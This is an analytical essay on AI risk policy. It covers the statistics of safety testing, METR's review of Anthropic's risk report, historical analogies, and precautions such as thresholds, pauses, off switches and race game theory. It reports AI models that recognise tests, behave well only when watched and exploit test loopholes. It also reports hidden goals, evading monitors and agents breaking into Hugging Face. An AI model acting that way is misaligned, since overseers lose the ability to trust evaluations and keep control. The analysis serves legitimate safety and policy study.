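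(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e⁻³ is about 0.05. So np is about 3, and the highest failure rate still consistent with the tests is about

3/n

To show that a system fails less than once in a million tasks, testers need about three million trials without a failure. If it fails once, they need about 4.7 million. The table shows what this would mean for a hypothetical system that performs a billion tasks a day.

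| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures still possible each day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A thousand bad recipes a day would be tolerable, but a thousand attempts to escape human control would not.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers' three million trials consist of 30,000 small variations on each of 100 situations. If the system always fails in certain kinds of situation and never in others, they have effectively run only 100 trials, and up to 3% of situations could still make it fail.

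The trials must also be representative, which is the hardest condition to meet. Today's models are not a representative sample of future models, and a more capable model will have opportunities that earlier ones never had. Testers also cannot give a model a real chance to seize power three million times to see what it does.

Engineers can often avoid running millions of trials by testing the parts separately. If three safeguards each fail no more than 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail together is at most one in a million. Supporting each 1% figure takes only about 300 trials without a failure. Bengio and colleagues also recommend several layers of protection for AI. But safeguards whose accidental failures are unrelated may still fail together against an intelligent opponent, who can look for a moment when all three are weak.

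### Models that notice tests

Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test *evaluation awareness*. A model with this ability could behave well only when it is being tested.

If a model recognizes 99% of tests and always behaves well in them, only one trial in a hundred provides any evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test. Testers would then need 300 million trials without a failure, instead of three million, to show a failure rate below one in a million. If the model recognizes every test, no number of trials would be enough to show this.

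Such a model could behave this way without plotting anything if it had learned during training that careful behavior is rewarded on tasks that resemble an exam. Cotra points out that it is hard to know whether companies' training has only taught models to do well on the tests for good behavior. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

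Real use avoids part of this problem. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) bases some of its confidence about Claude Opus 4.6 on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. That is good evidence against frequent, obvious failures, but it arrives only after release and does little to rule out misbehavior that a model would attempt only when it had a rare opportunity.

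### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic rated the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm "very low" in February 2026 and raised its rating to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR published its assessment of that claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

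A clean test result is weak evidence that a model is safe if the tests would probably have missed the danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the tests catch such goals 90% of the time, but only to about 8% if they catch them 20% of the time.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the company may have had reassuring evidence that they never saw. However, examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

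The timing is almost as troubling as the findings. Anthropic's report covered the period to July 15. METR's verdict on misalignment came 14 weeks later, and its verdict on automated research came 16 weeks later. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, 16 weeks brings as much progress as 32 weeks used to. An earlier review had a similar lag. In May, METR (2026) published its judgment that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of a very low risk from automated research.

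Even simple facts can take a long time to emerge. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million chats with contractors. The company disclosed this in August 2026. Checking whether a filter is on is much easier than finding out what a model would do if it could escape.

### Challenger and the swine flu vaccine

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The weather would be far colder than on any previous launch, and they feared, but couldn't prove, that the rubber seals in the boosters would not close properly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that managers had in effect asked them to prove the launch unsafe, when others usually had to show that a launch was safe. The managers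 went ahead with the launch, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

Casper and colleagues note that *Challenger*'s nine earlier successful missions helped lull people into ignoring the warnings. By the 3/n rule, the whole shuttle fleet's 24 safe flights ruled out only a failure rate above about 12%. Yet the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, found that some NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000.

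Better evidence was already in the files. The inquiry found that the seals had been damaged on all four of the coldest earlier flights, but on only three of the other twenty. Discussion before the launch had concentrated on the flights with damage, which hid the link between cold and damage. With time to examine the records they already had, the engineers could have learned about the danger without a disaster.

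Ten years earlier, the US government had made the opposite mistake. In February 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that scientists thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. About 45 million people were vaccinated that autumn, but the virus never spread beyond the base. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it, or about 450 cases in total. The government stopped the program in December.

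Officials had reason to worry about another 1918. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government, criticized them mainly for deciding at the same time to make the vaccine and to use it. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it, and started injections only if the virus appeared anywhere else. Waiting would have lost some time if a pandemic had come, but nobody would have been paralyzed by a vaccine that wasn't needed.

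In both cases a smaller precaution was available. NASA would have lost little by waiting for a warmer day, and the vaccine could have stayed in storage. People who want to slow AI down tend to compare it to the launch, while their opponents compare sweeping restrictions to the vaccine. Two cases can't show which mistake is more common, though Steel's wider look at history suggests governments more often act too late.

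### What should change people's minds?

Evidence should change people's views more when it fits one possibility much better than the other. The illustrative payoff table gives rough thresholds. Someone who puts the chance of state C at 50% favors a halt. They would need evidence a little more than twice as likely if state C is false as if it is true to prefer staged development, and evidence about 86 times as likely to prefer full speed. A skeptic who starts at 0.12% should switch from full speed to staged development after seeing evidence about ten times as likely if state C is true as if it is false.

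A cautious person could get such evidence from tests with a known success rate. One team could secretly train some models to have hidden bad goals, and another could try to pick them out from a larger group. If the searchers caught just over half of the bad models and never accused a good one, a clean result would be a little more than twice as likely for a good model as for a bad one. To make it 86 times as likely, they would have to catch almost 99% of the bad models. Even then, planted goals may be easier to find than natural ones, and the result would apply only to models like those in the test. So the methods would also have to keep working over several generations of more capable models. Researchers would have to publish their predictions before each generation, and outsiders would have to check the results.

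Another year without serious trouble from AI should reassure a cautious person only a little, because it is weak evidence about a danger that begins only with more capable systems.

A different problem for people who favor waiting is that almost any single warning can be explained away. After the Hugging Face break-in, a skeptic could reasonably reply that careless companies will have accidents whether or not AI is controllable in the long run. The break-in might then be only slightly more likely in state C, not ten times as likely. A model that passed every test and then evaded working monitors in real use would be harder to dismiss, as would a safety method that worked well on several generations of models and suddenly failed on the next. Anyone who wants to wait should name observations like these now, before they know which ones will occur.

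Advocates of waiting should also take early-warning thresholds seriously, because companies created them for this purpose. METR thinks Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one by mid-July. Crossing a threshold is far from proof that control will fail, and it wouldn't justify a halt for someone whose starting estimate is near 0.12%. But it is enough to justify modest measures such as outside testing and incident reports, which many advocates of waiting say they want anyway.

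A warning also does little good if nobody has to respond to it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a critic's complaint that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Some flexibility is useful when thresholds turn out to be badly designed, but it also lets a company reconsider how it must respond to a warning just when responding has become expensive.

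## Which precautions does the argument support?

Amodei wants AI companies to slow down without stopping, Irving wants them to pause now, and MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. All three could accept the same five-step argument for caution, because it concludes only that people should take *some* precautionary measures. To choose between measures, we have to ask four things about each one:

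1. What does it cost if capability levels off? In that case people didn't need the measure, and they have wasted whatever they gave up for it.
2. How far does it cut the risk if control fails?
3. Can people reverse it if it turns out to be a mistake?
4. Does it produce information that would improve later decisions?

The payoff table gives a rough way to weigh cost against effect. Suppose a measure gives up a share g of AI's benefits in states A and B, and removes a share r of the loss in state C. If state A still has a 50% chance, the measure beats full speed when the chance of state C is above

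55g / (1,000r + 100g)

Staged development gives up a fifth of the benefits and removes 94% of the loss, so this comes to 1.1%, as before. Someone who puts the chance of state C at 5% should accept any measure that removes a larger share of the loss than the share of the benefits it gives up. At 1%, the share of the loss removed has to be 5.4 times the share of the benefits given up, and at the skeptics' 0.12%, about 46 times. For a skeptic, a measure that gave up 1% of the benefits would therefore have to remove almost half of the loss, but one that gave up only 0.1% would have to remove just under 5%. So a skeptic can support even fairly weak measures if they give up very little of the benefits.

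The ratings in this table are judgments, since nobody has measured how much any of these measures would reduce the risk.

| Measure | Cost if capability levels off | Cut in the risk if control fails | Can people reverse it? | Does it produce information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation and incident reporting | Very small | Small, unless someone has to act on the findings | Yes | Yes, this is its main purpose |
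| Societal resilience | Small, since it also helps against ordinary threats | Moderate for limited failures, slight against far superior AI | Mostly, but nobody can recall a published model | Some |
| Commitments triggered by capability thresholds | Very small if AI never reaches them | Large if the tests work and the commitments bind | Yes | Yes, because developers have to test |
| Cap on the pace of development | Small, since there is little progress to hold back | Moderate, or large if AI research speeds up sharply | Yes | Yes, through more time with each model |
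| Temporary pause | Moderate | Depends on the research people do meanwhile | Yes, especially with an exit agreed in advance | Yes, about existing models |
| Indefinite halt | Large | Very large while it holds | In law, but perhaps not in practice | Little about the capability limit |

Outside evaluation, incident reporting and most work on resilience are justified on nearly every view. Threshold commitments are justified on almost as many, although a badly chosen threshold would also stop safe models. A cap on pace requires a somewhat higher estimate of the risk. For instance, a cap that gave up 10% of the benefits and removed 30% of the loss would be better than full speed once the chance of state C passed about 1.8%. Long pauses require a higher estimate still, and an indefinite halt requires the highest.

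### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every company building the most capable models give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.

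*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for a future law, including embedded evaluators and a requirement that companies assess the risks of their models. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), companies would have to do this whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, not only before a release. The timing matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them.

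California already requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, under a 2025 law known as SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how California implements the law to affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

On-site evaluators might also work faster than METR could from outside. Its verdicts on Anthropic came 14 and 16 weeks after the period they covered. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside large banks as a precedent. But this kind of supervision can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 outstanding warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The supervisors had found many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them. Evaluators at an AI company will reduce the risk only if somebody has to act on what they find.

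### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. The term means that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, for example through rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

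Sacks had made a fuller case in September. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they are the frontier. But he said they should stop asking the government, in return, to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause, with an approval process. He also questioned METR's independence. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

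Sacks is right that companies can do a lot without a law, and Anthropic has since done some of it. But his suspicion fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. As Parekh describes them, the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and obeying them would not protect those companies from lawsuits. A waiting period for the most capable models would hurt the leading company most. A government power to block training is easier to abuse, because established companies could lobby for a threshold just above their own latest models.

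Liability alone is too weak a deterrent for the largest disasters. It gives companies a reason to prevent harm they could pay for, but no company can pay more than it owns. Owners would lose no more money in a disaster that did ten times as much damage as their company was worth than in one that just bankrupted it, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

### Resilience instead of restriction

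The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should rely mainly on making society harder to damage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but stayed under human control. Researchers may invent new AI methods quickly, but companies need time to turn them into products, and people and organizations need even longer to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest effects to take decades. Meanwhile, more and more human work would consist of supervising AI. They don't think people need drastic policies or technical breakthroughs to stay in control.

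One reason they prefer resilience is that a model often lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful. Someone who asks for a persuasive email, for example, may want it for an advertisement or for a fraud. Email filters and browser warnings are better placed to stop the fraud, and they work whichever model wrote the message.

They also worry that restrictions would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Limiting advanced AI to a few companies would make those companies more powerful and leave society dependent on their safeguards. Drastic measures against superintelligence could then make things "much worse", because the real dangers would be familiar ones such as inequality. Since nobody can be sure which forecast is right, they want governments to treat reducing the uncertainty as a goal in itself. Like many advocates of precaution, they support incident reports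 and whistleblower protections.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, although people sometimes take their title to mean that AI will be dull. By November 2026 they were conceding a lot about the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They also accept that slowing the pace of change can give people valuable time.

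They still think human and organizational change will limit the pace more than capability will. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years, so they would look for ways to make trials faster and more efficient. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. Because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available, they don't want society's safety to depend on keeping those models out of the wrong hands.

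The case for resilience is strong because secure software and a good system for detecting new diseases would be worth having even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. They could also limit the damage in some cases where people lose control of AI. For example, the group of agents that Amodei fears would find it harder to take over the internet if companies had fixed more of the security flaws in their software.

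But slow adoption protects people less from a loss of control than from unemployment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although no customers had adopted them. A company can use AI to build more capable AI long before most hospitals use it for anything important. Far superior AI could also look for the weakest defense. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which sets out MIRI's strategy, Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic about relying on defense because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

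Some resilience measures are also irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor support open releases of models, partly so that defenders everywhere can use them, but acknowledge that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, nobody can recall every copy. Someone who is unsure whether AI is a normal technology should therefore support better software security without hesitation, but judge each open release of a more powerful model separately.

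### Thresholds and waiting periods

In September, Amodei was considering two ways to slow frontier AI development. Governments could limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, or they could block models that passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety. Parekh reports that by November Amodei preferred thresholds, because companies could then develop models faster by making them safer. A government agency would be able to stop a training run, which Parekh considers close to a license to train.

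Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a similar idea hours later. They want shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and developers could raise those limits only after proving their safeguards. They didn't mention a government role or any means of enforcement.

Thresholds work very well if AI capability levels off early, because a threshold that AI never reaches requires little beyond testing. But it is hard to know when a model has reached one. METR didn't have enough hard tasks ready to find the upper limit of Claude Mythos 5's abilities, and some models can recognize tests. An agency will often have to decide about a model whose abilities are unclear. It could allow the model until someone shows that it is above the threshold, or block it until someone shows that it is below. That choice could matter more than where the threshold is set.

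Amodei's waiting period needs less measurement. It would slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which companies use AI models to build better ones. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

To see what this would do, suppose the first generation of AI takes six months to build and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The table assumes that nobody makes any other progress during the waits.

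| Wait after each generation | Time for the first six generations | Time for the next six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | Less than a week |
| 14 days | 15 months | 3 months |
| 75 days | 27 months | 15 months |

The wait matters most when progress would otherwise be too fast for anyone to supervise. If each generation still took six months, a 75-day wait would make development at most about 40% slower. Companies could reduce this delay by having people and older models continue the work during the wait, but that would also weaken the speed limit.

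For now, Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets the gap between this and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of pressure from investors.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations would take AI beyond Anthropic's control, six 14-day waits would give humanity only 84 more days. By the same calculation, waits of 60 to 90 days would give it 12 to 18 months, about as much time as Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

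Häggström would still want a full stop. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down a little instead of stopping. This is a good objection if people would understand a model no better after 90 days than on the first day. But the wait would be worth much more than the extra days if people could use it to discover that the model was dangerous, and would then hold the model back.

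### Pauses and a slower decade

Anthropic has also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says no incident prompted the delay. The Straits Times reports that the delay let the company assign more people to protecting and monitoring its own systems, and helped it repair more than 18,000 security flaws in them. Parekh adds that over 100 more technical employees are now moving to safety and security work.

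The number of fixes is impressive but hard to interpret. Some may have been trivial, and Anthropic might have found the same flaws without delaying anything, since its own models did much of the searching. There is no similar figure for alignment, where a longer pause would have to achieve the most.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. Some employees of the leading companies disagree. *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026) reports that researchers haven't found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models, and that some insiders think companies should stop training new ones entirely.

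In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four coauthors at the AI Futures Project proposed a plan that is slower than Amodei's but isn't a halt. Axios' *First look* describes it as delaying superintelligence to 2040. The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and several companies in several countries would scale up slowly. Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders can check their work. Larsen says development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

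Only a high estimate of the risk would justify a delay this long. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the plan would postpone it by ten years. At 0.76 percentage points for each year of delay, the plan would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 7.6 points to save lives on balance, assuming superintelligence would have prevented every death. Someone who put the total risk at 5% couldn't justify the delay by the lives it would save, but if the risk is 50%, as Irving estimates, removing a sixth of it would be more than enough.

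The true toll would probably be much lower, because AI would keep improving during the decade. If weaker systems could prevent half of the deaths that superintelligence would prevent, the plan would need a cut of only 3.8 points. Counting future generations would lower the requirement further. The openness that Kokotajlo wants would also be useful without the delay, so a skeptic could support it while rejecting the date.

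### Being able to stop

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories, who include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't ask for a slowdown now. People who disagree about whether AI is developing too fast can still all want the ability to slow it down.

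Barnett and Scher want that ability to extend to a complete stop. Their proposed "Off Switch" is the set of technical, legal and institutional arrangements that countries would need to halt dangerous AI development on demand. For example, governments might monitor the specialized chips that developers need for large models and prepare emergency plans. MIRI hopes that countries would then use the switch and keep frontier development halted, possibly for decades, until researchers had good reason to think it could resume without a risk of catastrophe.

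Barnett and Scher argue that people who doubt the danger from misaligned AI should want an off switch too, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and other threats to national security. The off switch also illustrates option value. Suppose building it reduces AI's benefits by 1%, and in state C there is a 30% chance that governments would see the danger and use the switch in time. By the formula above, the switch is worth building if the chance of state C is more than about 0.2%.

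False alarms may do more harm. If there were also a one-in-ten chance that governments would halt harmless AI and never let it resume, the break-even point would rise to about 1.9%. An automatic expiry date would reduce this harm, but it could end a halt that people still needed. A switch that relied on chips would become less useful if companies learned to build dangerous systems with far fewer chips.

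Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits, and would carry some risk of locking in bad political conditions. Governments able to stop everyone else's AI might misuse that power. A halt could also be hard to end, because researchers studying only theory and existing models would learn little about whether capability levels off, and might never be sure enough about control to satisfy MIRI's condition.

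The payoff table still favors a halt at Irving's figure of 50%. At 5%, people should want governments to build the off switch but not use it yet.

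## Does caution still make sense if rivals go ahead?

In the payoff table, a single decision-maker chooses for the whole world, so if it slows down, everybody does. Real developers decide separately, and a company that stops may simply lose its customers and engineers to rivals who carry on.

Suppose two companies are racing to build superintelligence. The more careful one has a 60% chance of getting there first, and its system would have a 10% chance of escaping control. The other company's system would have a 15% chance. The overall risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 15%, or 12%. If the more careful company drops out, the risk rises to 15%. If the less careful one drops out instead, the risk falls to 10%. If the two were equally careful, the risk would stay the same whichever one left. So r, the share of the risk that a precaution removes, can be negative, positive or zero depending on who takes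 it.

This slightly understates the case for dropping out, because a company with no rival chasing it might take more time. If the careless company used that time to cut its risk below 12%, the careful one would have been right to leave. But every developer can persuade itself that it is the careful one, and some would be mistaken.

### A race between two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each decide whether to race without knowing what the other will do. Racing means developing AGI faster by putting less effort into safety.

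In an illustrative version of their game, the country that finishes first gains 100 and the other gains 20. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one races, it has an 80% chance of finishing first. If either country races, both lose c, the expected harm from losing control.

| What the countries do | Payoffs when c is 10 | Payoffs when c is 40 |
|---|---|---|
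| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one races | Racer 74, other 26 | Racer 44, other −4 |
| Both race | 50 each | 20 each |

When c is 10, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 74 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 instead of 26 if the rival races. The result is a *prisoner's dilemma* in which both countries race and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both held back.

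Racing against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of finishing first by 30 percentage points, and finishing first is worth 80 more than finishing second, so the expected gain from racing is 24. If c is above 24, a country whose rival holds back should hold back too. If losing control means a loss of 1,000, as it does for full speed in state C of the payoff table, c exceeds 24 when racing adds more than 2.4 percentage points to the risk of losing control.

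Mutual racing is still stable, though. If the rival is racing anyway, a country faces an expected loss of c whatever it does, so it may as well try to win. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a *trust dilemma*, because each side would hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same. Mutual racing is easier to escape if a second racer adds danger of its own. In this game, if the second racer added more than 24 to the expected loss, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

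A LessWrong post, *The AI race is not a prisoner’s dilemma*, gives a simpler test for a pause in which nobody builds superintelligence at all. Let W be the value of winning and D the size of the loss if control fails. A country should keep to the pause, provided its rival does, when the chance of losing control is above

W / (W + D)

The break-even chance of doom is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The formula leaves out the harm of losing to a rival because a rival that keeps to the pause can't win. Fear of losing matters only to someone who doubts that the rival will comply. One commenter noted that a leader who would otherwise die of old age might value winning enormously, which would raise the break-even chance.

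### When a moratorium serves self-interest

Many critics say no country would ever find it worthwhile to stop. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that a moratorium by one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reply in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with a model of a leading country and a laggard. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

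Each country either races or pauses. If a racing country wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. A pausing country can still win, and its system is then safe. Besides the size of the lead, the model has three main variables:

- **The winner's advantage, W**, runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race gains as much as the winner, to 1, where the loser gains nothing.
- **The public cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C**, is a multiple of the value of a safe win. Both countries pay it, whoever loses control.
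- **Technological uncertainty, σ** (sigma), measures how weakly a lead in capability predicts who will win.

If the other country pauses, a country should pause too when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (its chance of losing if both pause) − 1

The formula gives these thresholds for two evenly matched countries, along with those from a similar formula for pausing while the rival races.

| Assumptions | C at which a mutual pause is stable | C at which pausing is best even if the rival races |
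|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both countries race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they face a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 they both pause without needing to trust each other.

When countries are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. For example, if W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both paused, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. *The IAEA Solution* describes a possible remedy, a pact in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

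The threshold of 1.6 depends on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues chose with the help of expert surveys. At that risk, the threshold looks easy to meet, since human extinction is surely more than 1.6 times as bad as supremacy is good. If racing brought the same gain in speed at a risk of only 1%, C would have to be about 38, and at the skeptics' 0.12%, more than 320. Governments that disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about whether a moratorium is in their interest.

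Roussel and colleagues also assume that pausing removes all of the danger and that one country eventually wins. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but their formulas leave out state A, in which capability levels off and nobody wins. They acknowledge several other omissions. They model only two countries and expect that adding more would make a moratorium harder. The two countries decide once, agree about C, and cannot choose to continue more carefully. Each country acts as a single person would, although an American president has to think about the next election.

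An agreement to hold back is also easier to reach while general AI still looks far away. In one version of Abraham and colleagues' game, the countries choose a strategy and collect smaller returns each year until general AI arrives. With the numbers above and c at 10, if the yearly chance of arrival is 10%, holding back is stable when it earns at least 1.6 a year more than racing. If that chance is 50%, holding back has to earn at least 14 a year more.

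Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They cite the 2023 pause letter, the Bletchley Park summit, President Biden's executive order and the new AI safety institutes. These are decent evidence of concern, but none of them made a country stop building AI systems.

### Uncertainty can help or hinder agreement

Doubling σ halves the first threshold in the table, because a country has less reason to take risks for speed when speed is less likely to decide the race. Not knowing who is ahead can also reduce the danger. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that information about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the danger. Countries compete less if they discover they are far apart, but may sacrifice safety to get ahead if they discover they are close.

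Uncertainty about where the danger begins hurts cooperation much more than uncertainty about how bad it would be. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg report experiments on groups that have to cooperate to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. People cooperated when they knew where the threshold was, even if they didn't know how bad it would be to cross it, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where it was.

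The same thing could happen with AI. Imagine that exactly one of the next 100 increases in capability will make each country lose 1,000, and that each increase offers the temptation of 24 from the earlier game. If both countries knew which increase was the harmful one, they could agree to stop just before it. If all 100 are equally likely to be harmful, the first has an expected loss of only 10, so both countries go ahead. The expected loss from the next increase rises after each safe one, but it doesn't exceed 24 until they have made 59 increases, which together carried a 59% chance of disaster.

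Countries could still reach an agreement without knowing whether a loss of control would kill everyone or only ruin the economy, as long as both outcomes are bad enough. But they also don't know which model will be the first to escape control, which gives each country a reason to build just one more. An agreed capability threshold could help, even if it is somewhat arbitrary, because it gives countries a definite place to stop.

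Countries may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. If one estimates c at 10 and the other at 40, the first will race. The second will then do better by racing too, so the less worried country's estimate determines what both do.

### Carlsmith on restraint

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) describes what restraint could achieve and how it could go wrong. He works at Anthropic but writes for himself. He complains that some people accept that humanity might need a slowdown to survive but oppose one anyway. In his view, they are saying that if a slowdown does prove necessary, "our plan is to die".

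*Individual restraint* is what one developer can do without anyone's permission. The developer can "burn a lead", which means using its head start to work on safety, or it can drop out of the race. But a company with a three-month lead has only three months to use this way, and dropping out does not slow the other developers.

*Collective restraint* is restraint by several developers at once. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about achieving it within a country. An agency could require each company to prove that its next step is safe, as aviation regulators do for aircraft. The agency wouldn't need to build AI itself or pass one company's secrets to another. Amodei wants laws as well as promises from Anthropic for the same reason.

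No international agency has every country's trust. To get a new system approved, an American company would have to show its methods to international inspectors, and an inspector secretly working for China could pass them to a hidden Chinese project. Carlsmith therefore thinks rivals would find it harder to agree on how to approve new systems than to agree to stop everything. But countries would find a treaty less attractive if it had no way to approve new systems.

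Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power. Countries might merge their research into a single project, or one country might use military dominance to stop the others. Searching everywhere for forbidden research could require frightening amounts of surveillance. And if democracies slowed down more than authoritarian states, they could lose their lead, perhaps permanently. Carlsmith thinks advocates of AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. He also mentions the risk of a political backlash and, like Bostrom, the danger of a sudden jump in capabilities after a pause.

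He still thinks governments should prepare to restrain AI, and that a large coalition could probably make a pause last at least a few years. He doubts it could last for decades, because algorithms keep improving. By one estimate he cites, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leader paused and this trend continued, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. Progress might slow during a pause because fewer people would be working on it, or AI researchers might speed it up.

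Carlsmith works for Anthropic, which has an obvious stake in any rule that would stop its work. But he wants much stricter domestic rules than AI companies now face, so the essay is hard to dismiss as a defense of the company.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Even developers who care only about the common good can go too fast. In 1859 Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same and hadn't, but it took only one person. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the *unilateralist's curse*. When several people can each take an action alone, whoever is most optimistic about it decides for everyone.

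Suppose releasing a certain AI system would do harm, and each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of N developers releases it is

1 − 0.84^N

The chance is about 50% for four developers, 58% for five and 82% for ten. If the five instead decided by majority vote and respected the result, it would fall to about 3%.

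AI developers read much of the same research, so their mistakes probably overlap, which weakens the curse. But the calculation leaves out profit, which gives them all a reason to be optimistic.

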